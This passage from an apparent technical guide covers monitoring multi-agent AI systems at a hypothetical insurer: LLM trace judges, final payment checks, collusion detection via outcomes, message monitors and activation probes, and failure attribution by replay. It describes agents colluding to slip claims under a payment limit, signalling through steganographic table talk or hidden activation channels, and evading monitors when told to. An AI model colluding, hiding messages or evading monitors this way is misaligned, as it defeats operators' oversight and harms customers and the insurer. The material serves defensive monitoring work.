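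To limit drift, the software can resend the customer's request and the insurer's approved rules to each agent at every call. *MasDrift*, a study cited by Chen and colleagues, found that returning agents to the original request this way reduced unauthorised actions.

### Automated judges that read traces

A person can't read 20,000 traces a month, so many firms will want to use a language model as a judge. The judge receives a trace and a list of failure types, and outputs which failures occurred and at which step.

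Cemri and colleagues' judge, built on OpenAI's o1, agreed with experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. The 94% overstates how well the judge detects failures, because most failure types are absent from most traces. If a trace contained two of the 14 types, a judge that reported nothing would still get 12 labels right, or 86%. The o1 judge missed about 23% of the failures that the experts had marked.

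Newer judges also miss errors. In *MASIF*, two people audited the reports of a judge built on Gemini 3.1 Pro for 45 traces. Both accepted 64 of the 73 errors they reviewed, but together they found 21 others that the judge had missed. Chen and colleagues compared a language model with ordinary code on the same decisions, some from runs with deliberate tampering. The code caught 78.7% of the decisions that violated a requirement, compared with 59.0% for the language model. The insurer should use code to check any property it can write as a rule.

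Agreement between judges doesn't establish accuracy. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) report that two models labelling the same traces agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82, but both could have made the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues showed that shared mistakes distort scores, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer itself. Their judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. At the insurer, a judge that also took "claim date" to mean the day of the loss would approve the burst-pipe payment.

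Requiring evidence makes a judge's reports easier to check. In *EAIR* (2026), a judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol read 100 of Cemri and colleagues' traces and reported a problem in 29, citing a step and an exact quotation for each. A program can confirm that each quotation appears in the trace, but that doesn't show that the judge interpreted it correctly or that the other 71 traces were sound.

The insurer therefore has to calibrate its judge against claims that people have audited, including claims the judge passed. Suppose the judge flags 400 of 20,000 claims, and handlers find that 200 of them were wrongly decided. The handlers also audit 600 of the 19,600 unflagged claims, chosen at random, and find three wrong. Scaled up, that suggests 98 missed errors, so the judge caught about two-thirds of the total:

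200 / (200 + 98) ≈ 67%

With only three errors in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 285, which puts the judge's catch rate between 41% and 91%. Even so, the audit shows that the system fails property 5. The 1% limit allows 200 wrong decisions. The handlers have already found that many among the flagged claims, and the three errors in the sample put the total over the limit. The 1,000 audits would take about 167 hours, and the insurer must repeat them when the judge or any of the agents changes.

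The handlers should record whether the decision was right, not which type of failure caused a wrong one. Whether a policy covered a burst pipe is much easier to settle than the type of failure, which people often disagree about. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators independently labelled the category and location of each failure, and all three fully supported the final label in only 34.9% of 536 cases. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports initial agreement between annotators (kappa) of only about 0.3 to 0.4 for similar labels.

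### Checking the outcome against the original task

The *MASIF* results suggest that a check after every agent would raise too many alarms, because 54.3% of the successful runs contained a local error, as did 75.2% of the failed ones. If those rates applied to the insurer and 1% of its decisions were wrong, an alarm on every local error would flag about 10,750 correctly decided claims and 150 of the 200 wrong ones.

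Every agent can also pass its own check while the system fails at its task. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program written by ChatDev's agents. The reviewing agent confirmed that the code compiled but never tested it against the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check of the finished program against the original request, ChatDev's success rate on a set of programming tasks rose by 15.6 percentage points with the same model. The trial covered a small number of tasks in one framework, but it is good evidence that a missing final check can matter more than the quality of the individual agents.

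The insurer should run the final check before paying a claim. The check should determine the loss date, amount and cover from the customer's message, the invoice and the policy, without using the claim record or the agents' summaries. The gateway then compares the results with the payment request and sends any mismatch to a person. Here, the check would find that the pipe burst on 28 March, before the policy began on 1 April. If it started from the claim record instead, it would repeat the intake agent's mistake.

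One extra model call per claim would add only 4% to the insurer's 500,000 calls a month. Claim handlers' time would cost more. If the check wrongly stopped 2% of claims, handlers would spend about 67 hours a month on 400 false alarms, and the affected customers would wait longer for their money. Stricter checks can block a much larger share of requests. When Chen and colleagues added a gate that refused to proceed if the list of requirements looked incomplete or unreliable, it rejected between 11% and 46% of ordinary requests, depending on the model.

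A final check looks only at the result, so it can't replace the rules for properties 1 to 4. It also can't use evidence that nobody collected. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that even a stronger verifier can't recover what no earlier step retrieved. If the customer never said when the pipe burst, the check should send the claim to someone who can ask her.

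## Detecting collusion between agents

Suppose supplier A's platform scores its agents by how many claims they finish without human involvement. A customer's invoice comes to $2,090, slightly over the limit for automatic payment. The intake agent leaves out a $100 item, which brings the total just under the limit, and adds a harmless-looking remark to the claim record. The triage agent is supposed to question totals just under the limit, but when the remark is there, it releases the claim as routine.

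This is collusion, in which some agents coordinate towards a goal their principals did not approve, at the expense of the system's purpose. If intake had overlooked the item and triage had failed to notice, it would be a coordination failure, because both agents would still have been trying to settle the claim correctly. Private coordination can also be legitimate. For example, triage might tell the fraud check that it suspects a customer but keep this out of any notes that intake could quote in a letter to her.

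Each agent's record looks acceptable by itself. The intake agent's record contains a small omission, and the triage agent's contains a correct decision on a claim for $1,990. The evidence of collusion is in the connection between the two records, because the triage agent would have acted differently without the remark.

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) define collusion as agents communicating, even indirectly, and then taking actions that the operator considers harmful. The definition leaves out the agents' interests because it isn't clear that language models have consistent ones. Rose and colleagues would prefer to require that the communication caused the actions, but require only a correlation because an investigator can't always rerun events with a message removed. A deployer sometimes can, and can then test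 whether the message caused the actions.

### Outcomes, messages and activations

Evidence of collusion can come from what the agents achieve, what they write, or their activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes.

| Evidence | Access needed | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, such as prices, allocations and losses | The log and a baseline for honest behaviour | Gains or losses that chance doesn't explain | Rare collusion, or collusion that leaves the totals normal |
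| Messages | The text of every channel | Plans that agents state openly | Unlogged channels and hidden signals |
| Activations | The inside of each running model | A goal that an agent never puts in writing | Any agent whose supplier keeps its model closed |

The insurer has the first two for the agents it configured or built. It can't access any agent's activations, because it rents the models behind its own agents and supplier C runs the fraud check.

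### Measuring what a coalition gains

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measure collusion by its outcomes. They give a team of agents a task in which every combination of choices earns a known score, the sum of the agents' individual rewards. The agents discuss the task for several rounds and then act. Since the score of any combination is easy to compute, an auditor can work out what the team would have scored if some agents had chosen differently.

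The team's regret is the gap between the best possible score and the actual one:

*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*)

When the best combination *x*\* is unknown, the result of a run without collusion can replace it. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it.

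In a hypothetical example, four agents each choose a software task. Agents A and B falsely tell C and D that the best remaining tasks are taken.

| Agent | Reward in the best plan | Reward earned | Most it could have earned by switching alone | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (coalition) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B (coalition) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 26 | 17 | | |

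The team's regret is 26 − 17 = 9, and the coalition advantage is 4 − 0 = 4. If a misunderstanding had hurt all four agents equally, the team would still have regret, but the coalition advantage would be zero. Coalition advantage therefore helps to distinguish collusion from a shared mistake, though it would miss a coalition that harms itself as well as the team.

It also assumes that the auditor knows which agents to suspect. The insurer's five agents could form 25 different coalitions of two to four members, and the more of these an auditor tests, the more likely one is to look collusive by chance. Live claims also come without a score, so the insurer learns whether a decision was right only when somebody audits it.

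### What agents say and what they do

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models in three environments: hospitals transferring patients, a software team dividing up work tickets, and a group scheduling meetings. In the main experiment, they gave two agents a private channel, without instructing them to collude, and compared the results with runs where all agents shared one public channel. They also had GPT-5.4 score the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

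| Change compared with a public channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |
| Message score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The paper takes the left-hand column as a sign that most models tend to collude unprompted. The count of 11 is weak evidence for this, because if the private channel had no effect, each model would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and 11 or more of 19 would rise about a third of the time. (For 15 or more, the chance is about 1%.) The private channel also gave the pair an extra way to communicate, so the study can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of talking more. Most readers would see teamwork in the paper's own example of an unprompted private message, in which an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that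 its partner pick another to avoid duplicating work.

There is better evidence for a gap between what agents say and what they do. Across the 19 models, those that sounded more collusive did not gain more, and the message score was slightly negatively correlated with the coalition advantage (−0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it). Nakamura and colleagues describe "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but then often choose ordinary actions, perhaps because they coordinate badly or because no good collusive option exists. A monitor that reads only messages would flag plans that had no effect, and could miss a pair of agents that gained without saying anything suspicious.

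Monitoring only the team's overall performance can also miss collusion. In the hospital environment, coalitions that included the agent controlling shared supplies usually benefited from pursuing their own reward, yet the team's regret stayed at the level of honest runs. Coalitions of ordinary department agents, which had fewer options, did worse. At the insurer, triage deserves the closest attention because it decides which claims the payment agent may settle without a person.

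### Looking inside the models

Earlier work has shown that language models can hide information in normal-looking text, and text monitors can't detect a signal that looks like ordinary conversation. Several groups have therefore trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input.

These studies mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest run, with ties counting as half. If two collusive runs score 9 and 6 and two honest runs score 7 and 2, the collusive run scores higher in three of the four collusive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks runs, but not how many false alarms it would raise at a usable threshold.

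Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a three-part benchmark. Core has 50 committee discussions in 17 fields, where some agents receive secret instructions to push the group towards a particular option. Transfer has six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review. Stego is a blackjack game in which one player signals the card count to another through public table talk. The researchers trained probes on Core to score each agent, combined the agents' scores into a group score, and applied the same probes to the other two parts without retraining.

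On Stego, the best method of combining probe scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for each of four open-weight models. Language models that read the transcripts couldn't tell collusive games from non-collusive ones without examples of such signalling. Given examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 collusive runs. However, no single method of combining scores was best across all the tasks, and a deployer would have to choose one in advance. The probes also transferred only partly to other researchers' environments, where agents colluded without instructions. In one of those environments, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

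A probe needs labelled examples of collusion, which a deployer is unlikely to have. Molinari and Bettineschi avoid this need by translating activations into words the model is disposed to say, a representation called the J-space. Their detector looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group. With four agents, the clearest case is a concept present in both members of a pair and in neither of the others. Just before replying, concepts related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared in the J-space of 86 of 100 colluders, compared with 33 of the same 100 agents when they were given honest instructions.

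| Part of NARCBench | J-space detector, no labels | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.921 | 0.993 |
| Transfer | 0.519 | 0.729 |
| Stego | 0.991 | 0.999 |

The figures are average AUROCs over four models. On Transfer, the J-space detector did little better than guessing. It assumes that honest agents all have the same role, so that only collusion gives a pair something in common that the others lack. In Transfer the roles can differ, with one developer facing three reviewers, for example. Each agent in Transfer also spoke only once, and the detector improves with more rounds. It also requires all the agents to run on the same model. The insurer's agents have five different roles and come from three suppliers, so the method would not suit them even if the suppliers opened their models.

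Agents can also bypass text altogether by passing activations directly to one another, which is faster than writing messages. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, monitor such a channel in simulated auctions, where a cartel of bidders tries to keep prices low. Their monitor has three layers:

1. It measures how far a private message differs from normal ones.
2. It compares the receiver's likely bids with those in a matching run where the message was blocked or harmless.
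3. It looks for internal features that are rare or absent in normal messages, mainly to help a person interpret the alarm.

A collusion monitor trained only on honest communication reached an average AUROC of 0.993 when sender and receiver used the same model, and 0.854 when they used different ones. With 25 to 100 bidders on a single small model, its AUROC stayed at or above 0.917.

These conditions were favourable. The models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The researchers optimised the secret signal in advance and told the receiver to expect a private message and infer the intent. The figures of 0.993 and 0.854 also combine results for this hidden signalling and for collusion in open text. Most importantly, the second layer had a matching control run for every event it scored, whereas a live system would have to generate those runs. In the larger auctions this layer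 alone separated the cases perfectly, so the comparison with a control run seems to account for most of the detection performance.

### What the probes actually detect

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows that a probe with a near-perfect AUROC on NARCBench mostly detects whether an agent has been instructed to collude, rather than whether it has decided to. The study reran the committee scenarios with Qwen3-14B and added a second task about approving code changes, for 3,976 episodes in all. Some agents refused the instruction to collude, which made it possible to separate the instruction from the decision. The paper identifies three pitfalls in earlier tests.

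A collusion detector can score well on a benchmark just by using the outcome of the discussion. NARCBench's Core scores a discussion after the committee has voted, so a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990. The same rule detects no collusion before the vote.

A probe meant to detect collusion can respond to the instruction to collude rather than to the collusion itself. A probe trained by NARCBench's method scored 0.46 at telling colluders from agents who had refused, no better than chance. A second published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman had to rebuild because its code wasn't available, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. When the researchers added refusers to the training data, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the text the model was reading. With the other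 task and with two other models, it fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

The third pitfall is in the comparison with text monitors. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, so a monitor that reads the discussion has little to find. Mohsin and Rahman built what they call the best possible reader of the positions agents take in public, and it caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Four of their own text monitors did better, probably by picking up cues such as tone, so 5% isn't a ceiling for text monitors. Even those four missed most attempts.

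| Monitor | Attempts caught before the vote, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Rule that reads the votes | 0% |
| Probe trained by NARCBench's method | 6% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 20% |
| Best language model acting as judge | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest cases | 86% |

The 6% comes from a probe with an AUROC of 0.78, which shows that AUROC is a poor guide to practical use. The 86% comes from the probe that mostly detects the instruction. The 45% is a better indication of how well a probe can detect a decision, because every agent in that probe's main training set got the same invitation and could choose whether to join, so the instruction couldn't distinguish those that joined from those that didn't.

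NARCBench's Core results are the most doubtful, because both the votes and the instruction to collude could explain them. The instruction could also explain its Transfer and Stego results, since only colluders received it in those tests too. Mohsin and Rahman did not test the J-space detector, but it runs on the same benchmark, and the concepts that colluding pairs share might come from the instruction that only those two agents received. The auction monitor is less vulnerable to this problem. In the tests with 25 to 100 bidders, the honest cases included cartel members whose private message the researchers had blocked, so the cartel's objective alone couldn't explain the result. Colosseum's coalition advantage is based on what agents do, so the instruction problem doesn't affect it, but it can only be calculated after they have acted.

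A probe that detects instructions could still be useful. For example, it could warn an insurer that hidden text in a claim form had told the intake agent to help a fraudster, before the agent acted on it. The probe also recognised agents whose collusive goal came from training, with no instruction in the prompt (AUROC 0.995), though at its original threshold it flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs. Performance also falls when agents know about the monitor. One version normally caught 87% of attempts, but only 55% when the colluders were told to evade it.

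Collusion is hardest to assess when nobody instructed the agents to collude. On one set of such episodes from other researchers, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their plans openly. In the environment that Rose and colleagues tested, agents almost never discussed their plans openly. A deployer can't know beforehand which way its own agents would behave.

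### Nine true alarms and 400 false ones

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose an insurer's agents process 20,000 claims a month and collude on 1 in every 2,000. A monitor that catches 90% of collusion and wrongly flags 2% of honest claims would flag 9 of the 10 claims involving collusion and about 400 of the 19,990 honest ones.

| | Claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
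| Collusive | 10 | 9 |
| Honest | 19,990 | 400 |
| Total | 20,000 | 409 |

If *p* is the share of collusive claims, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is genuine is:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 9 / 409 ≈ 2.2%

A person would have to review about 45 flagged claims to find one case of collusion. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.045% for half the flagged claims to be actual collusion. Few studies are large enough to measure a rate that low. Mohsin and Rahman's largest set of honest episodes contained 3,894, so a 0.045% rate would correspond to fewer than two false alarms.

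A threshold set in one setting can also produce more false alarms in another. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from committee votes to code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5%. Moving a probe from code review to committee votes produced 4%. The insurer would have to reset any detector's threshold using its own honest claims.

Adding a second check would help if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would reduce the 409 alarms to about 8 true and 8 false. But the Colosseum results suggest that messages and outcomes may tend to reveal different cases, and if so, requiring both to look suspicious would discard many genuine cases of collusion.

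### What a deployer can do from outside

Competition authorities have long had to detect cartels without knowing what the members are thinking. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the authorities' methods into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring and audits, market design, and governance, and proposes equivalents for AI agents. Nobody has tested most of these equivalents on language models in live use.

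Sanctions and leniency work poorly on AI agents. A fine deters a company because the company persists and wants to keep its money, whereas a deployer can easily reset or copy an agent. An agent may also take part in a harmful pattern without representing it as collusion, so it would have nothing to confess in exchange for leniency. Monitoring and market design are more promising, and the insurer can apply both with black-box access, where it sees only each agent's inputs and outputs.

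The insurer can start by removing opportunities for collusion. It can stop scoring agents on how many claims they finish without a person, replace free-text remarks with fixed fields, and close unmonitored channels like the one the agents used in the Hugging Face incident. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion. When a coalition spread false information, checking agents' statements against shared records also significantly reduced it. In the invoice example, the final check described in the previous section would compare the payment with the invoice and stop the payment. The insurer can prevent the loss this way without proving collusion, because the check works whether intake omitted the item by mistake or on purpose.

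Statistical screens, which procurement authorities use to find suspicious bids, can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single claim. The insurer could count payments between $1,900 and $2,000 each month. If 3% of claims normally fall in that range, it should expect about 600, and chance alone will rarely push the number above 672 (three standard deviations above the expected count). A higher count would justify an investigation, though the cause could be a common repair that costs $1,950 rather than collusion. Agents built on the same model may also behave alike without coordinating, so a pattern alone doesn't establish collusion.

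Replaying a suspicious claim gives better evidence because it tests whether the message changed the decision. In a test environment that can't issue payments, the insurer could run the triage agent 20 times on the original record and 20 times on a copy with the same facts but no remark. If triage released the claim 19 times with the remark and 8 times without it, the remark almost certainly affected the decision. A person would still have to judge whether the remark had a legitimate meaning. If triage makes five model calls per run, replaying all 409 flagged claims would take about 82,000 calls, adding roughly a sixth to the insurer's monthly volume.

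A replay that shows no difference doesn't rule out collusion, since the agents could signal through the timing or order of messages instead of the wording. The insurer also can't replay exchanges inside supplier C's fraud check. The screens detect only large effects. If a coalition affected ten claims a month and kept each decision plausible, the count of payments near the limit would barely change. The random audit of 300 claims would have about a 14% chance of including any of the ten, so it would take seven months on average before the audit included one.

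## Responding to an alarm: review, finding the cause and stopping agents

The collusion monitor in the previous section would raise about 400 alarms a month, nearly all of them false. If a claims handler needs 15 minutes to review each one, the reviews would take about 100 hours a month, or nearly two-thirds of a full-time job. False alarms from the final check before payment could add another 67 hours.

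Alarms also arrive unevenly. If a storm produced 200 in two days, one handler working eight hours a day would need more than six days to clear them. The insurer wouldn't detect the delay with its existing rules, because a claim counts as dealt with under property 2 once the system passes it to a person. So the insurer needs a separate time limit for the review.

### Reducing the number of reviews

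The insurer can raise the alarm threshold, reserve full review for the most serious alarms, or let software handle alarms about actions it can still undo. The table compares these options for the collusion monitor. All the figures are invented.

| Approach | Full reviews a month | Hours a month | Collusive claims fully reviewed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alarm | 409 | 102 | 9 |
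| Raise the threshold, so that the monitor flags 0.5% of honest claims and 60% of collusive ones | 106 | 27 | 6 |
| Review claims above $1,000 fully and spend two minutes on each of the rest | 109 | 37 | 3 |
| Hold the payment while software rechecks the claim, and review only those that fail | 107 | 27 | 7 |

A higher threshold misses more cases, and these go unnoticed because nobody reviews claims that raised no alarm. Grouping by amount gives six collusive claims only a two-minute look. An agent could also move a $1,900 claim into the less serious group by paying it in two parts. Severity should depend on the total at stake and on whether the insurer could get the money back.

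Automatic handling suits payments that haven't been sent yet, because a held payment is easy to release but a completed one may be impossible to recover. However, the recheck can repeat the agents' mistake, and in the table it wrongly clears two collusive claims. Handlers should review a random sample of the claims the software clears, though a sample of 20 a month would have only about a 13% chance of including at least one of those two.

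Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, suggest using monitors to rank runs for review. A handler with 50 hours a month could then review the 200 most suspicious claims, however many crossed a threshold. Some of those 200 places should still go to claims picked at random from further down the list, because otherwise no one would review a type of failure that the monitor scores low.

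### The cost of detecting failures in real time

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at their current volume doesn't exist yet. Their example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's outputs for policy violations as it runs and, they report, could add more than 20% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic later cut the overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a full analysis only on what that check flagged.

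If the light check adds a share *c*₁ to the cost, the full analysis adds *c*₂, and a share *r* of the traffic goes on to the full analysis, the total overhead is:

*c*₁ + *r* × *c*₂

If a light check on all traffic adds 0.6% overhead, and a full analysis adds 20% but runs only on the 2% of traffic that the light check flags, the total overhead is 1%. However, violations that the light check misses never reach the full analysis. If each stage catches 90% of the violations that reach it, the two together catch 81%.

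Checking how several agents' steps fit together could take more computation than running those classifiers, which look for forbidden content in a model's output. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested five models as live supervisors of agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor read the run so far and could replace the action, though only once per run. The supervisors wrote between about 1,000 and 8,700 tokens (fragments of words) per check, and the two that wrote the most also prevented the most failures. The insurer can limit the computation because most of its claims involve only one irreversible step, the payment, which can wait a minute for the check.

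Human reviewers also limit how well a deployer can respond to alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres, where analysts watch company networks for attacks, experience burnout. Many of the alerts these analysts receive are false, and they routinely miss important ones. The burnout figure doesn't measure missed alerts, and network alerts differ from insurance claims, so the insurer has to measure how well its own reviewers perform.

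### Testing the reviewers and the detectors

The insurer can add dummy claims with known faults to the review queue and count how many faults the handlers catch. It should also give the same handlers similar claims with no time limit. Suppose they catch 24 of 40 faults (60%) under normal load and 36 of 40 (90%) without time pressure. The gap of 30 percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the workload is almost certainly causing handlers to miss faults. If they caught 60% in both conditions, the insurer should improve the handlers' training or the evidence they see. Reliably detecting a smaller gap, such as 80% against 90%, would take about 200 faults in each condition.

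Planting many faults can distort the test, because handlers who find faults more often may stay more alert. Without planted faults, a handler finds something wrong about once in 45 reviews. Adding 40 would make it about once in nine. Planting five a month would disturb the work less, but the insurer would need eight months to collect 40 results.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a benchmark that mixes errors injected by researchers with errors that agents made unprompted. One trained classifier located 77.8% of the injected errors but only 30.9% of the natural ones. Much of this gap may come from differences between the tasks, since every coding failure was injected. On tasks where agents used tools, the gap was 8.5 percentage points and could be due to chance. The insurer can reduce the problem by copying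 past errors, such as the burst-pipe claim, with new names and dates. The gateway should block any payment on these dummy claims.

The insurer should also track the override rate, which is the share of reviewed claims where the handler changes the agents' decision. A rate near zero could mean that the agents decided well or that the handler approves everything. Time per case and whether the handler catches the planted faults help to show which. If a handler's reviews shorten from 15 minutes to four late in a shift and the handler starts missing planted faults, the insurer should shorten the shift or assign fewer claims.

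Detectors need the same kind of test, including correctly handled claims to measure false alarms. Canale and Soulis gave their supervisors 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success. Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened in 59 of the failing runs and two of the successful ones, while GPT-6 Luna intervened in eight of the successful ones. Gemini's false-alarm rate of 8% would mean nearly 1,600 interventions a month in claims that the insurer's agents had handled correctly. But with only 25 successful runs, Gemini's true rate could be from 1% to 26%.

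A model that explains failures well may still be a poor live monitor. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given a complete run and told it had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45 percentage points. As a live supervisor of the same runs, it raised the rate by 31 points, the smallest gain of the five models. The insurer should therefore test a model separately for explaining failures and for live monitoring.

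### Three reasons the cause can stay hidden

Once a handler confirms that a claim went wrong, somebody has to find out why, and an incomplete record makes that harder. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a test of whether agents' logs are sufficient for diagnosis, cites earlier work in which full traces improved attribution by up to 76.5% over traces that held only the agents' outputs. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) describes a method that traces errors partly through handoff instructions, which it can use only if the software logged them. If supplier C's fraud check caused the insurer's error, investigators would probably find only a score with no explanation.

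Even with a full record, the step that caused a failure can be hard to identify, because a mistake may look plausible until its effects appear many steps later. Researchers call finding that step failure attribution, and the results below show how often language models get it wrong.

Some failures have no single decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif searched 596 failures by customer-service agents for the first change to the database that made the correct result unreachable, and found one in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing the task. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) classified 33% of 391 errors in agents' traces as root errors, 40% as passed on from earlier steps and 27% as making existing problems worse. Traces contained 2.0 to 6.2 errors on average, depending on the type of task.

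Looking for one agent at fault in the burst-pipe claim would mislead an investigator. A correction by either the intake agent or the policy-lookup agent would have stopped the payment. An investigator who blamed the earliest step where a correction would have worked would pick intake, but the underlying fault was the ambiguous field name, which isn't a step in the trace.

### How well models name the agent and the step

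*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. Three experts identified the responsible agent and step for each failure. This took them 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

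The researchers then gave the logs to language models. GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but only in 14.2% of cases. On the shorter runs, that was barely better than guessing. On logs of more than 90 steps, its step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several of them to name the step directly. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model on the activations of an open-weight model as it read each trace.

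| Judge | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025) | 53% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| ReCast | Not reported | 45% | Not reported | 33% |

The table's rows aren't strictly comparable. Jin and colleagues used 182 of the failures, while Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so a single long run would shift their accuracy on long runs by almost four points. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also claims the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When. But even the best methods in the table miss the step in nearly half of the short runs and about 60% of the long ones.

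A high score doesn't prove that a method can trace an error through a run. ReCast found 91.4% of the injected errors in a later benchmark, Who&When Pro. But Xu and Gao showed that in two of that benchmark's agent systems, a simple word-based classifier could find 95% to 100% of the errors by reading each step's reasoning in isolation. On the benchmarks that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time.

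A deployer can use ReCast's approach without access to its suppliers' models, because the activations come from the model that reads the trace, not from the agents. The approach needs training examples, and Jin and colleagues used about 1,500 failed runs. An insurer without such a collection could ask an ordinary model for a shortlist of suspect steps. It could also add up the model's answers over many failures to see which agent causes the most. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested identified that agent correctly, although they often got individual cases wrong.

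### Replaying a run with one step changed

A judge's answer is a guess based on the log, and a replay can test it. The investigator restores the system to its state just before the suspect step, changes that step and lets the agents continue. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that a complete rerun may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change, which is why the replay keeps the earlier steps fixed.

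The investigator also needs a control group, in which the agents continue from the same point with the original step unchanged. Canale and Soulis ran five continuations of each kind and measured the difference in success rates:

repair = success rate with the changed step − success rate with the original step

In one example, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. With a corrected email, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five when the original email was sent again, an improvement of 80 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash's correction instead changed the amount of an earlier refund. This made things worse, as none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five in its control group.

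The best of 13 models achieved an average repair of 51 points over 62 failures, though no difference between models was statistically significant. When the researchers picked a step at random and replayed it unchanged, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, so a single successful replay is weak evidence that the investigator has found the cause.

Five replays may also be too few. If three of five succeed with the change and one of five without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 26% of the time. With 12 of 20 against 4 of 20, that probability is about 1%. Testing five suspect steps on one claim with 20 replays in each group would take 200 runs and up to 5,000 model calls, or 1% of the insurer's monthly volume. That much testing is reasonable for a serious error, but too much to repeat for every alarm.

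Restoring the earlier state accurately can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then restored them and ran a fixed script. Nine of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 diverged when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the position of the random number generator, and including it removed every divergence. The restored copies had all agreed with one another, so only a comparison with the original run exposed the fault. The final outcomes never differed, and the test involved no language model, so the effect on real agents is unknown.

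The insurer probably can't repeat a run exactly, because the models run on its suppliers' servers and their outputs vary. It can instead compare success rates over many replays, as long as the control group behaves much like the live system. The replay must use a dummy bank and the policy database as it stood on the day of the claim. If supplier B has withdrawn the model version that handled the claim, the replay tests a different system. For the fraud check, the insurer has to reuse the recorded score, which may be wrong for the changed run.

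Changing one step at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the system declines a valid claim because the policy-lookup agent misread an expiry date and the fraud check returned too high a score. Correcting either error alone leaves the claim declined. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides responsibility between such steps using the Shapley value, which averages each correction's effect over every possible order of corrections. Here, the second correction reverses the decision in either order, so each error gets half the responsibility. The developer has checked the method only on synthetic cases with known causes.

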